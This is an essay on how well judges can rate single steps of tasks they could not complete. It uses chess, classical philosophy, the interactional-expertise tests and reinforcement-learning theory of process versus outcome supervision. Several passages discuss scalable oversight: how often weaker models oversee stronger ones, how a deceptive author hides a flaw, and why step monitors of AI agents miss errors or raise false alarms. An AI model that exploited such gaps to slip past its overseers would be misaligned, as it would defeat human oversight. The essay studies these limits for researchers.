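# Judging single steps of tasks one cannot complete

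## What it means to judge a step without being able to do the task

People often judge single steps of work that they could not do themselves. A newspaper reader might spot an arithmetic error in an economist's argument, and a patient might notice that a doctor has prescribed a drug the patient is allergic to. Such judgments range from reliable to worthless, and philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what makes the difference. The question now matters in practice because AI companies ask people to rate or approve single actions of systems that outperform them.

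In November 2006, Vladimir Kramnik, the reigning world chess champion, played a match in Bonn against the program Deep Fritz. On his 34th move in the second game, he moved his queen to e3, and Deep Fritz checkmated him on the next move. A club player could never have reached that position against Deep Fritz, but can see from the board that Kramnik's move is a mistake, because it lets Deep Fritz put the white queen next to his king, where a knight protects the queen and the king has nowhere to go.

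Three moves earlier, Kramnik had pushed a pawn at the edge of the board because he wanted to play for a win. Commentators, including the American grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, worried about the plan. The club player can say little about the pawn move, because its merit depended on the long, complicated play that followed. The same judge can therefore judge only the later of these two moves, even though the same player made both in the same game.

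Kramnik could play chess at the highest level. He later explained that he had planned the queen move five moves in advance and rechecked it after every move. So being able to do a task does not guarantee that someone will judge each step correctly, either.

A *step* is one action or line of reasoning in a longer task, small enough to judge by itself, such as a chess move, a line of code, or a command that an AI agent (a system that acts on a computer by itself) sends to a machine. A *run* is the whole sequence of steps from the start of a task to its end, which researchers often call a "trajectory" or "trace". A *judge* is the person or program that rates a step, whether or not they could do the task. *Whole-task competence* is the ability to carry a task through to a good result unaided, which Kramnik had and the club player lacks.

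### Valid, making progress, or best

"Is this a good step?" can mean at least three things. A step is *valid* if it contains no error and breaks no rule, given what came before. It *makes progress* if it raises the chance that the task will succeed. It is the *best step* if no available alternative is better.

A school problem shows how far these come apart. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times its numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5; find the numerator. Call the numerator x. Then x/(3x − 7) = 2/5, and cross-multiplying gives 5x = 6x − 14. Here are four lines that a student might write next:

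| Next line | Valid? | Makes progress? | Best step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x = 6x + 14 | no | no | no |
| 10x = 12x − 28 | yes | no | no |
| −x = −14 | yes | yes | no |
| x = 14 | yes | yes | yes |

The second line only doubles both sides of the equation. This step is correct, but a student could keep doubling forever without making a mistake or reaching an answer.

Something close to this happened at OpenAI, where people rated the steps of a language model's solutions to mathematics problems for *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The problem above comes from the labelling screen they used. Labellers marked a step "neutral" if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, "positive" if it also moved towards the solution, and "negative" otherwise. In an early phase, they rated several candidates for each next step, and the solution then continued from a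 randomly selected positive candidate, or from a neutral one if none was positive. Many solutions got stuck in long sequences of neutral steps that sounded sensible but made little progress.

Wrong steps can also lead to a correct answer. A student who turns 5x = 6x − 14 into −x = 14, and that into x = 14, has made two sign errors but still gets the right answer. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of methods for rating reasoning steps, stresses that neither validity nor usefulness implies the other. It cites a benchmark in which 51.8% of the correct answers to olympiad-level problems rested on flawed reasoning, which a judge who saw only the answers would not catch.

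A judge also needs different things for each of the three standards. To judge validity, they need the step and what came before it. Sometimes no human judge is needed, and *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), a guide for researchers, recommends mechanical checks wherever they exist, such as verifying the arithmetic, running a proof checker or replaying the commands an agent issued.

Progress requires a forecast, and the forecast depends on who carries on from there. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, define it as the change in the likelihood of a correct final answer from before the step to after it. Suppose a solver merely restates the question. A very strong solver who takes over will succeed before the restatement and after it, so the change is zero. But the change is also close to zero for a helpful step, because the strong solver did not need the help. (Theorists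 handle this with the notions of value and advantage, which they always define relative to a particular player.)

To say that a step is the best one, a judge has to compare it with the alternatives. Someone has to think of those alternatives, and thinking of good steps is most of doing the task. A judge who can't do the whole task will therefore probably fail at this kind of judgment first.

In chess, the first two standards are hard to separate. Kramnik's queen move was legal and was an error only because of what came next, so even calling it a mistake required a forecast, in this case of one move. Judging the pawn move required looking much further ahead. Rejecting a move also takes less work than approving it. A single mating reply is enough to reject the queen move, while approving it would have required considering every reply.

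### Two old answers: the doctor and the householder

In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates and Critias discuss whether temperance could be a "science of science", a knowledge of what one knows and does not know. Socrates grants that this would be very useful, because people who had it could govern a city without error by giving each job to those who understood it.

Socrates then asks how someone who has only knowledge about knowledge would tell a real doctor from a pretender. That person could tell at most that the man knows something. To find out whether he knows medicine, the examiner must consider him in cases of health and disease, and ask whether his words are true and his acts right. Critias agrees that nobody "but a doctor" could judge either, because doing so requires knowledge of medicine. Socrates concludes that a craftsman can pick out only people who share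 his craft.

The steps Socrates wants to check here are particular statements and particular treatments. His argument that the examiner needs medical knowledge is strong, because general cleverness isn't enough to tell whether a dose is right. But it doesn't show that the examiner has to be a doctor. Seeing a mate in one takes some knowledge of chess, but only a small part of what Kramnik knew.

In *Politics*, Book III, chapter 11, Aristotle considers the same view as an objection to letting ordinary citizens elect magistrates and call them to account. The objection is that only a physician can judge a cure, and that the same holds for every other art. Aristotle replies that a crowd may judge better together than each of its members does alone. He also replies that "physician" includes intelligent people who have studied medicine but don't treat patients, and that we trust their judgment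 as much as the professors'. His best-known reply is that in some arts the maker is not the best judge of the product. The master of a house judges it better than the builder, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges the feast better than the cook.

The householder judges the result once the work is over. After one winter she knows that the roof leaks, but she does not know which joint the builder should have cut differently, and she could not have told him to stop during the work. Aristotle more or less concedes this in Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he writes that people with experience in a field understand how a work comes about, while the inexperienced "must be content" if they can see whether it has turned out well or badly.

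Plato and Aristotle disagree less than it seems. They could both be right, because Plato's doctor judges steps while Aristotle's householder judges results. Aristotle's direct challenge to Plato is his other example, the person who has studied medicine without practising it. He does not explain how much study is enough, or what such a person can judge.

### Interactional expertise

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists of science Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguished the expertise of people who can contribute to a field from that of people who can only interact with those who do. The second kind is now called *interactional expertise*. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins describes it as the ability to converse expertly about a skill without being able to practise it. People acquire it through long immersion in the talk of practitioners.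 Collins argues that the language of tennis would not exist if nobody played, but that someone who never plays can learn it from those who do.

This is meant to cover judging as well as talking. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of reading notes on the pair's 2007 book, gives the example of an architect who has never laid a tile but can still recommend tiles. Peer reviewers and project managers are in a similar position. As Collins told Physics World, no expert in a big collaboration can have every technical skill the work requires.

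Collins tested the idea on himself. He had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, but he could not do their calculations, write their papers or help build their detectors. In a first test, a gravitational-wave physicist asked Collins and a second physicist from the field seven technical questions. Nine other physicists then read the answers with the names removed. Seven could not tell which answers were Collins's, and two thought he was the physicist.

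That test concerned talk. A second one, which Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes, bears more directly on judging, because this time people of differing expertise also marked the answers. There were eight new questions, and markers gave each answer from 1 point ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), so the maximum was 32. These are the average totals:

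| Who answered | Marks from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from 2 other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
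| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists rated their colleagues' answers 8 points higher than those of astronomers in a neighbouring field. Collins rated them 10 points higher, so he could tell good answers from weak ones about as well as the specialists did. The gap was 4 points for the social scientists who knew his work and only 2 points for the other two, who rated everyone about the same. People who knew less about the field were worse at judging the answers, as Plato would expect, but judging them well did not require being able to do the physics.

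Collins also made mistakes. He was sure that he was right, and the physicists wrong, about why one might build a detector underground. After many inquiries, he found that his answer had been correct about ten years earlier, but he had lost touch with the field and missed a change. Physicists had since learned that the disturbance he had in mind, from moving air, was small, and that the serious one came from tiny ripples in the ground. His mistake was a *false alarm*, which is when a judge rejects a sound step.

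The study is very small. It had only one person of Collins's kind, who was also the author, and between one and four markers in each group. The markers also judged written answers to exam questions rather than steps in live research. I find the boundary of the concept hard to draw, and I am not the first. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) admit that they have not settled which side of it peer reviewers fall on, since reviewers mostly talk and read but clearly do contribute.

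Practitioners also judge a piece of work by things outside it, such as the record of whoever produced it. In 1996 Joe Weber, whose claims to have detected gravitational waves had started a long controversy, published a paper with new evidence for them. Collins asked around the field and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber's credibility was too low by then. Collins writes that to an outsider the paper looks like a possible Nobel prize. A judge who sees one step, and knows nothing of the record of whoever produced it, cannot judge it this way.

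### Judges of AI systems, and how to test them

AI systems are often designed to outperform the people who judge them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, who see something tautological in relying on humans to monitor systems built to improve on human performance. Researchers call the general problem *scalable oversight*, which Bowman and colleagues defined in 2022 as overseeing systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes this definition and finds no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

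More staff would solve only part of the problem. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) divides the capacity for oversight into understanding of the work, including the expertise it requires, and resources such as labour and monitoring tools. Adding ten reviewers who cannot follow a proof increases the resources but not the understanding.

Developers who train AI systems also choose between judging steps and judging results. *Outcome supervision* trains a system on whether its final result was right, while *process supervision* trains it on ratings of its single steps. A human who rates results is in the position of Aristotle's householder, and one who rates steps is in the position of Plato's examiner. Outcome ratings are easy to get where a program can check the answer, but the textbook chapter in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they do not show which step caused a success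 or a failure. Step ratings do show this if the judge gets them right.

Whether judges without whole-task competence do get them right is an empirical question, and a study needs three things to answer it.

Showing that someone can judge a step without being able to do the task requires a measure of their own ability at the task. Credentials are a poor substitute. Collins later asked two physicists from other specialties to mark the same answers, and the marks of one were close to random. Skill at judging is also a poor substitute, because it is what is being studied. Lightman and colleagues admitted only labellers who agreed with the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on a screening test. That is sensible quality control, but it doesn't show whether the labellers could have solved the problems. If they could, their ratings are evidence about competent people checking work,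 not about people judging steps of tasks they can't do.

Testing whether someone can judge a step requires a measure of the step's quality that does not come from the judge. A chess engine, a proof checker, or an experimenter who planted the error can supply one. Collins had to use the specialists' opinion as his standard, and where he disagreed with them, it took considerable investigation to establish who was right. The measure also has to fit the standard being tested. A proof checker can verify that 10x = 12x − 28 follows from the previous line, but not whether it was a good step to take.

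Studying this kind of judgment requires a gap in ability between judge and performer, preferably one of known size. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) rated AI models on a scale like the one used for chess players and estimated how often weaker models would succeed in overseeing a stronger one in four games. When the stronger model was 400 points ahead, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in a debating game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fell further against stronger models. These figures are for whole games, not single steps, but the same gap produced success rates that differed more than fivefold, so a judge's record in one kind of task is weak evidence about another.

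## What theory says about good steps and good results

Most of the theory about steps and results comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn to act from rewards. Its basic quantity is *value*, the expected result from a given point. Choose a particular player and write V(s) for the average result this player gets from position s onwards. If a task can only succeed or fail, V(s) is the player's chance of success from there. Write Q(s, a) for the average result if someone takes step a in position s and the player then carries on. The *advantage* of the step is the difference:

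A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A step with a positive advantage is better than what the player would on average have done at that point.

Value and advantage both depend on who continues. A sharp sacrifice in chess may raise a grandmaster's chance of winning and ruin a beginner's, because the beginner will not find the follow-up. (Chess engines can supply values for nearly perfect play, which is one reason researchers like chess.)

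### How advantages add up

A hypothetical climbing wall has two routes, each three moves long. The left route offers no choices, and its last hold gives way 40% of the time. On the right route, the climber must choose among ten holds for the last move, and only one bears weight. Novices toss a coin to pick a route and choose the last hold at random. They therefore succeed 60% of the time on the left, 10% on the right, and 35% overall.

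Now take a judge who cannot climb, but who has a record of how often novices succeeded after each possible move:

| | Left route | Right route, with the good hold |
|---|---|---|
| Novices' success rate at the start | 35% | 35% |
| After the first move | 60% | 10% |
| After the second move | 60% | 10% |
| After choosing the last hold | 60% | 100% |
| Sum of the three advantages | 25 points | 65 points |
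| Success rate of a climber who always does this | 60% | 100% |

In both columns, the novices' 35% plus the sum of the advantages equals the success rate of the climber who always makes those moves. This is an instance of the *performance difference lemma*, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved for runs of unlimited length. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) gives a version for runs of H steps and traces the lemma back to Howard in 1960. If J is a player's expected result from the start, the lemma says:

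J(new) − J(old) = the expected sum of A(s, a) over all steps of the new player's run

The advantages here are the old player's, added up along a run played by the new player. The proof is short when only the final result counts. The advantage of a step is then the average change in the old player's value from before the step to after it. When we add up these changes along a run, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the value at the end minus the value at the start. The value at the end is the actual result, which averages J(new), and the value at the start is J(old).

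A judge can therefore improve on a mediocre player while knowing only how that player would fare. If every chosen step has an advantage of at least zero, the sum of the advantages cannot be negative, so the new player does at least as well as the old one. On the climbing wall, the judge uses its record to recommend the left route, and a climber who takes this advice succeeds 60% of the time instead of 35%.

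But the judge has also missed the perfect route. The first move to the right has an advantage of −25 points because novices who make it usually fall. To fix this, the moves are rated again by how well climbers do when they follow the judge's advice. These climbers choose the good hold after moving right, so the first move to the right is now rated 100%. Kakade and Langford describe this loop, called policy iteration, and note that it reaches the best possible values if the ratings are exact.

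A very weak player may succeed too rarely for a judge to rate steps by counting the player's successes. Kakade and Langford give the example of a row of positions with a goal at the right-hand end, where two of the three available actions lead left and one leads right. A player who acts at random in a row of 50 positions needs about 10^15 moves on average to reach the goal. The judge would never see a success and would rate every step at zero. Setlur and colleagues pointed out the opposite problem with a very strong player, who succeeds anyway and so gains almost nothing from a helpful step.

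The lemma also requires the ratings to be right in the positions the new player reaches, which the old player may have rarely seen. A judge who learned from mediocre games might be unable to judge a good one. Kakade and Langford's solution is to follow the new advice only occasionally, so that most of the run stays in positions the old player often reached. This guarantees a small improvement. If results lie between 0 and 1, and the recommended steps have an average advantage of 0.1 in the positions the old player visits, the guaranteed gain from one such update is 0.00125.

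### How rating errors add up

Real ratings are not exact. Suppose that a judge's rating of every step is off by at most e, where the true value of a step, Q*, is the expected result if the best possible play follows it. In each position, the player takes the step with the highest rating. Call that step b, and call the truly best step a. Then:

- rating(b) ≥ rating(a), because the player chose b
- Q*(b) ≥ rating(b) − e, because the rating of b is at most e too high
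- rating(a) ≥ Q*(a) − e, because the rating of a is at most e too low
- so Q*(b) ≥ Q*(a) − 2e

Each step therefore loses at most 2e compared with the best step. If we apply the performance difference lemma with the best player as the old player, these losses can add up to 2eH over H steps. In their draft textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Jiang and Kakade (2019) credit Singh and Yee (1994) with the version for endless runs in which later rewards count for less.

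The bound grows quickly with the number of steps. A judge would be exceptionally accurate if it could estimate the chance of success after any step to within one percentage point. Yet over 50 steps, the bound would still allow a loss of 2 × 1 × 50 = 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing.

The bound describes the worst case. A run loses the full 2e at a step only if the judge underrates the best step by e and overrates by e an alternative that is exactly 2e worse. It loses 2eH only if this happens at every step. In many positions, no alternative is within 2e of the best step, so the judge's errors do no harm. If only one step in ten has an alternative that close, the loss is at most a tenth of the bound.

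The formula is only partly reassuring, for two reasons. First, choosing the top-rated step favours steps that the judge overrates, so the errors that matter are not a random sample of all errors. Second, e is the judge's largest error anywhere, whereas tests usually measure the average error. Agarwal and colleagues explain that a player who follows the ratings may reach positions very different from those where someone checked the ratings, and that the ratings in those new positions could be arbitrarily bad. A judge with a small average error can therefore lead to a far larger loss than the formula gives when the average replaces e.

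The same arithmetic weakens the favorable result about mediocre players. If the ratings of a mediocre player's values are off by up to e, a player who follows them may do as much as 2eH worse than the mediocre player.

### False alarms in long runs

Judgments of validity are usually yes or no, and their errors add up differently. Suppose an AI agent takes 50 steps to do a task, and 1% of its steps are bad. A judge catches 90% of the bad steps and wrongly flags 2% of the sound ones.

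The judge accepts a sound step 98% of the time, so the chance that it accepts all 50 steps of a flawless run is 0.98^50, or 36%. It therefore stops about 64% of flawless runs at least once. Out of 10,000 steps, 100 are bad and the judge catches 90 of them, but it also rejects 198 of the 9,900 sound ones, so only 90 of its 288 alarms, about 31%, are real.

The judge is still useful. Without one, about 39% of runs contain a bad step. If someone correctly repairs every bad step that the judge catches, only about 5% do. The figures change with the length of the run:

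| Steps in the run | Runs with a bad step, no judge | Runs with a bad step the judge missed | Flawless runs stopped at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 18% |
| 50 | 39% | 5% | 64% |
| 200 | 87% | 18% | 98% |

The judge would have to cut its false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1% to stop only 5% of flawless 50-step runs. About 90% of the alarms would then be real. For long runs, reducing false alarms may be worth more than catching the last few bad steps, especially if the person handling the alarms starts to ignore them.

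These calculations assume that errors are independent from step to step, which is often unrealistic. A judge who always rejects a particular sound but unfamiliar technique will stop the runs that use it repeatedly and few others, so fewer than 64% of flawless runs get stopped. Missed errors can cluster too. If the 10% of bad steps that the judge misses are all of one kind, and an agent tends to make that kind of error, the judge will miss every one of them.

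Every bad step also counts as a failure in the table. That is right for a proof, where one invalid line breaks the argument, but an agent that opens the wrong file can usually close it again. The harm from a missed error is the value lost, which again depends on how well whoever continues the task can recover.

### Is checking easier than producing?

All of this takes the judge's error rates as given. Many people who work on AI oversight expect these rates to be low because they think checking work is easier than doing it. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, called it a very general principle that evaluation is easier than generation in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk to other researchers. He was more cautious in an interview with 80,000 Hours, saying the principle holds "for a lot of tasks that we care about", including alignment research.

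Some of Leike's examples come from everyday life. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and customers can choose a smartphone they could not build. These are mostly judgments of results, like those of Aristotle's householder. Another example is closer to judging steps. People are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but if an AI assistant points to a line and gives an input that triggers a bug, a person can check this claim much more easily than they could have found the bug. Leike also mentioned exceptions. Encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature.

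He also appealed to computer science. The class *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The class *P* contains the ones a computer can solve quickly. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some trial and error, while checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Computer scientists generally believe NP is larger than P, which would mean that for some problems, solutions are much easier to check than to find.

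This argument has a gap, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. If NP is larger than P, as is generally believed, some of those solutions are harder to produce than to check, but it doesn't follow that the same is true of problems whose solutions are hard to check.

Outside NP, checking an example can even be harder than producing one. It is easy to write a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. A single line that prints a word will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program it is given, whether that program halts.

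Defenders of the principle can reply that nobody needs to check an arbitrary program. If a customer receives a program that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and halts if it finds one, they cannot tell whether it halts, but they can send it back and ask for a simpler one. This is a good reply when a simpler product would do just as well. It is weaker for a judge who rates the steps of a stronger player, because rejecting every step the judge does not understand produces false alarms. A club player who applied this rule to Kramnik would reject most of his good moves along with the bad ones.

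Deception can also make judging harder. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, and a dishonest author needs to hide only one flaw. A second reviewer or AI system can look for the flaw and show it to the judge, as in Leike's example of the bug. This works if the helper finds the flaw and can demonstrate it briefly. Leike wants to repeat this process, with people supervising assistants that help them supervise stronger ones. He concedes that it is hard to know when to trust an assistant whose work nobody can check directly.

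Another, more formal reply is that the halting example compares two different problems, producing a program of your choice and deciding whether someone else's program halts. For a single yes-or-no problem, if some algorithm finds a proof whenever one exists and reports when there is none, a checker can ignore any proof it receives and run the algorithm itself. So checking is never harder than producing if we can choose how to check.

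This is correct, but it doesn't help judges who can't complete the task, because running the algorithm would mean doing the task themselves.

A short, checkable proof of the final answer doesn't make each step checkable either. Suppose someone solving a sudoku writes a 7 in an empty cell. Anyone can check that the step breaks no rule, because there is no other 7 in the same row, column or box, but this doesn't show that the 7 belongs there. If it does, the completed grid is a short proof, but the judge doesn't have that grid when the solver writes the 7 and would have to solve the puzzle to get it. To show that the 7 is wrong, the judge would have to rule out every way of completing the grid with the 7 in place.

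Other claims about steps may have no short proof. Proving that a chess move wins requires an answer to every possible reply, then an answer to every reply to that answer, and so on. Rejecting a step can be much easier, as it was with Kramnik's queen move.

The principle is therefore most plausible for flaws that someone can demonstrate briefly and for work that includes its own proof, such as mathematics written for a computer proof checker. It is least plausible for progress, because the evidence that a step makes progress often comes from later steps that nobody has taken yet.

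### Learning from results instead

If steps are this hard to judge, developers might prefer to train on results alone. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) argue that the usual objection to this (results do not show which step was to blame) matters less than people think. They proved that, under certain conditions, learning from results requires at most polynomially more data than learning from step ratings. The extra data needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of steps H, rather than doubling with every additional step.

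Jia and colleagues take a fixed collection of runs, each with its total reward, and look for step rewards that add up to the totals. They can then use these estimates as if a judge had supplied them. The method is like working out the price of each item in a shop from receipts that show only totals. You learn little from one receipt, but if the same items appear in many different combinations, only one set of prices fits.

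The estimates could be badly wrong and still add up to the right total if an error early in the run cancels one later on. The proof addresses this by comparing runs that pass through the same position. What happens after that position doesn't depend on how the run got there, so the same beginning occurs with many endings. An error in the beginning can cancel the errors in all of those endings only if they share the same error, in which case the totals still come out right.

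They also prove that if a system gets the advantages of *any* player as step rewards, the behavior that earns the most reward is still the best for the original task, because by the performance difference lemma the two totals differ only by a constant. This doesn't hold if the rewards are Q, the plain chance of success after each step. On the climbing wall, the left route would collect 60 + 60 + 60 = 180 points and the right route only 10 + 10 + 100 = 120. The system would learn to go left because it would earn points at every move for a chance of success it already had after the first.

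The main theorem requires strong conditions: the total reward must be the sum of the step rewards, and the data must include, reasonably often, every step a better player would need in every position. The second condition, called *coverage*, is easier to meet when different runs pass through the same positions. Jia and colleagues point out that it is much harder to meet when a language model writes text and the "position" is everything it has written so far. Two runs that diverge then never reach the same position again, so the data must cover whole runs. If a player chooses at random between two options at each of 50 steps, any particular run comes up about once in 10^15 tries.

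In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) later proved that when step rewards add up to the run's total reward, the lack of step rewards introduces one additional factor of H, which no method can avoid. But when a run counts as a success only if every step succeeds, a learner may need on the order of 2^H runs, even if the data cover every step well. Suppose a combination lock has 50 switches and opens only if all of them are in the right position. A failed attempt doesn't tell you which switches were wrong, so you may have to try all 2^50 combinations. If each switch clicked when you set it correctly, you would need to try at most two positions per switch.

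Even short tasks can require far more data to learn from results than from step rewards. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, studied systems that choose which runs to try instead of learning from a fixed collection. They found that learning from results is often feasible here too. But they also constructed a two-step task in which the data needed grows exponentially with the number of features that determine the reward. With step rewards, known methods solve the same task with data that grows only with the square of that number.

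Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reaches the most pessimistic conclusion about learning from results. Suppose we can judge whether step t was sound only by whether the runs eventually succeeded. Each later step preserves at most a share η of the statistical difference that step t made. If each step has a 5% chance of turning a sound partial solution into a flawed one, and the same chance of accidentally repairing a flawed one, then η = (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81. By the final step, H, at most η^(H−t) of the original difference is left, and the number of runs needed to detect it grows exponentially with the number of later steps.

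With n runs, we can therefore judge only steps that lie within a certain distance of the end, which Emadi calls the critical horizon:

critical horizon ≈ ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η)

Here Δ² measures how much the good and bad versions of the step differed initially. With a million runs and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 110 steps if η = 0.9 and about 32 if η = 0.7. More data hardly help, because doubling the number of runs at η = 0.9 adds fewer than 7 steps. Continuing many times from the same position also helps only a little, because the continuations tend to succeed or fail together. If their results have a correlation of 0.1, any number of them is worth at most 10 independent ones.

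Both theorems can be true because they assume different things. Jia and colleagues assume good coverage and a total reward that is the sum of the step rewards. Emadi assumes that every step blurs information about earlier steps by at least a fixed proportion, and that success is a single yes or no at the end. Emadi also says that coverage in this setting gets exponentially worse as the run gets longer, so Jia and colleagues' theorem does not apply there. In practice, the disagreement is about which assumptions fit a given task. Jia and colleagues' assumptions better fit a robot that often returns to the same few positions, while Emadi's better fit a language model that writes a long argument with one checkable answer.

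Emadi's result is less alarming than it looks, because if the trace of an early step fades before the end of the run, the step had little effect on whether the run succeeded. In the example with a million runs, if the chance of success is around 50%, a step 110 steps before the end changes it by only about 0.05 percentage points. A developer who cares only about results loses little by misjudging one such step, although many small losses could add up. Someone who wants every step to be sound for its own sake, say because a step might do harm outside the task, loses much more.

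In tasks where every step has to be right, a bad step ruins the run for good. The more steps follow a good step, the less evidence the final result gives that it was good, because the run will probably fail later anyway. Emadi warns against adding up step scores in such tasks. If each of 100 steps is correct 99% of the time, the average run gets 99 points out of 100, but only 37% of runs are entirely correct.

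How closely the result follows from the steps also matters for AI judges. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that reasons about a piece of work before giving a verdict, and that learns only from whether the verdict was right. Its reasoning has to contain information about which steps of the work were correct if three conditions hold: the model gets good at the verdicts, it cannot reach them without reasoning, and the correctness of the steps largely determines the outcome. The third condition fails where flawed reasoning often leads to correct answers, as it did in the olympiad benchmark that Lee and Hockenmaier cite, and the model can then give accurate verdicts without learning much about the steps.

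Emadi recommends inspecting the run at intermediate points when results are not enough, and spacing those points evenly if every step obscures the past equally. To keep the amount of data manageable, the number of inspections has to grow almost in proportion to the length of the run. But Emadi, like Jia and colleagues, compares results with step labels that are *correct*. Judges who make mistakes may still be good enough if their errors are random. Someone who mishears one click in ten can open the combination lock by trying each switch several times, but not if they mishear the same switch in the same way every time.

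## Chess: judges measured against near-perfect engines

In chess, researchers can measure both the judge's skill and the quality of the step. Players' ratings measure their skill, and chess programs, usually called *engines*, evaluate moves more accurately than any human can.

A player's *Elo rating* depends on their results. It rises when they score better than expected and falls when they score worse. If a win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point, someone rated d points above their opponent can expect to score

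1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points per game. This is 0.64 for a lead of 100, 0.76 for 200 and 0.91 for 400. Players with at least 2000 count as experts, and Magnus Carlsen, then the world champion, had 2859 in November 2022. Chess websites use similar scales, but a player's rating there may differ considerably from their official one.

Engines overtook the best humans about thirty years ago. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) recounts how Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning world champion, in 1997. Twenty years later, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, an engine already far stronger than any human, and lost none. Even today's engines are not perfect, although databases give the exact result for endings with at most six pieces.

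Engines usually evaluate positions in pawns. A value of +1.00 means that White is ahead by the equivalent of about one pawn. Researchers often convert this value into a chance of winning, then measure a move by how much it lowers that chance. The best move doesn't lower it, while a blunder can lose the game. In reinforcement learning terms, this drop is the negative of the move's advantage under near-perfect play.

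Chess writers had a shorthand for such judgments long before engines existed. A mark after a move rates the step, with "!" for a good move, "?" for a mistake, and "??" for a blunder. *Chess annotation symbols*, a reference article, explains that "?!" usually means a dubious move that may be hard to refute. Other signs rate the position, and so correspond to value. "=" means the position is equal, "±" means White has a clear advantage, and "+–" means White's advantage is decisive.

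### Judging a position in five seconds

A move is only as good as the position it leads to, so judging moves requires some ability to judge positions. *Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) measured this ability in 63 players, from candidate masters to some of the best in the world. Eight of them were rated above 2700, a level only 39 people had reached at the time.

Each player saw 56 positions for five seconds each and rated each one on a seven-level scale, from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black. A player's error was the number of levels between their answer and the evaluation of the engine Fritz 12. A player who answered "equal" when White had a clear advantage was off by two levels, because "small advantage" lies in between.

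| Judge | Elo rating | Number of players | Average error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate masters | 2000–2199 | 14 | 1.58 |
| Masters | 2200–2399 | 15 | 1.52 |
| International players | 2400–2599 | 17 | 1.39 |
| World-class players | 2600 and above | 17 | 1.17 |
| Someone who always answers "equal" | any | (calculated) | 1.71 |

The last row is a baseline I added for comparison and is not from the study. The positions were spread evenly over the seven levels, so someone who called every position equal would have been off by 12/7 levels on average. The candidate masters did only 8% better than this, and the world-class players 32% better.

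The comparison is slightly unfair to the players, because always giving the middle answer avoids large errors without identifying which side is better. A candidate master who correctly sees that White is ahead, but overestimates White's advantage by two levels, gives a more useful answer than someone who says "equal", and may still get a worse score. Even so, the first impressions of very strong players were often far from the engine's evaluation.

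Players' ratings explained 44% of the variation in their average error. In the line that Chassy and colleagues fitted, average error falls by about 0.07 levels for every 100 rating points and would reach zero at a rating of 4366, some 1,500 points above Carlsen's. Extended to lower ratings, the line reaches the error of the "always equal" judge at about 1990. Nobody rated below 2000 took part, so this doesn't show that weaker players' impressions are worthless.

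The test was also hard. Five seconds leave almost no time to work out what will happen next, and the researchers left out positions in which a king was in check or in danger of checkmate. A weak player is most likely to understand such positions, as with Kramnik's queen move. And judging a position differs slightly from judging a move. Someone who overrates White's chances in every position can still compare two of White's moves correctly, because the same error affects both.

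Chassy and colleagues summarize two older studies of weaker players. Holding (1979) gave players three minutes per position, and Charness (1981) gave them ten seconds per endgame position. The best players in both studies were rated between 1800 and 2000. In both, the better players gave better evaluations, so playing skill also matters for judging below expert level, even when players have three minutes to think.

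Chassy and colleagues contrast their 44% with a 2012 experiment by Moxley and others, in which players had five minutes to choose a move and skill explained only 15% of the variation in move quality. The difference might mean that skill matters more for judging positions than for choosing moves, which would be a problem for judges who cannot play well. But the newer study also used more positions per player and covered a wider range of skill, both of which tend to raise the percentage.

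### What engines found in experts' notes

Chess annotators judge single moves with hours or days to think, instead of five seconds. Until the 1990s, nobody could check the annotators' notes against a much stronger player.

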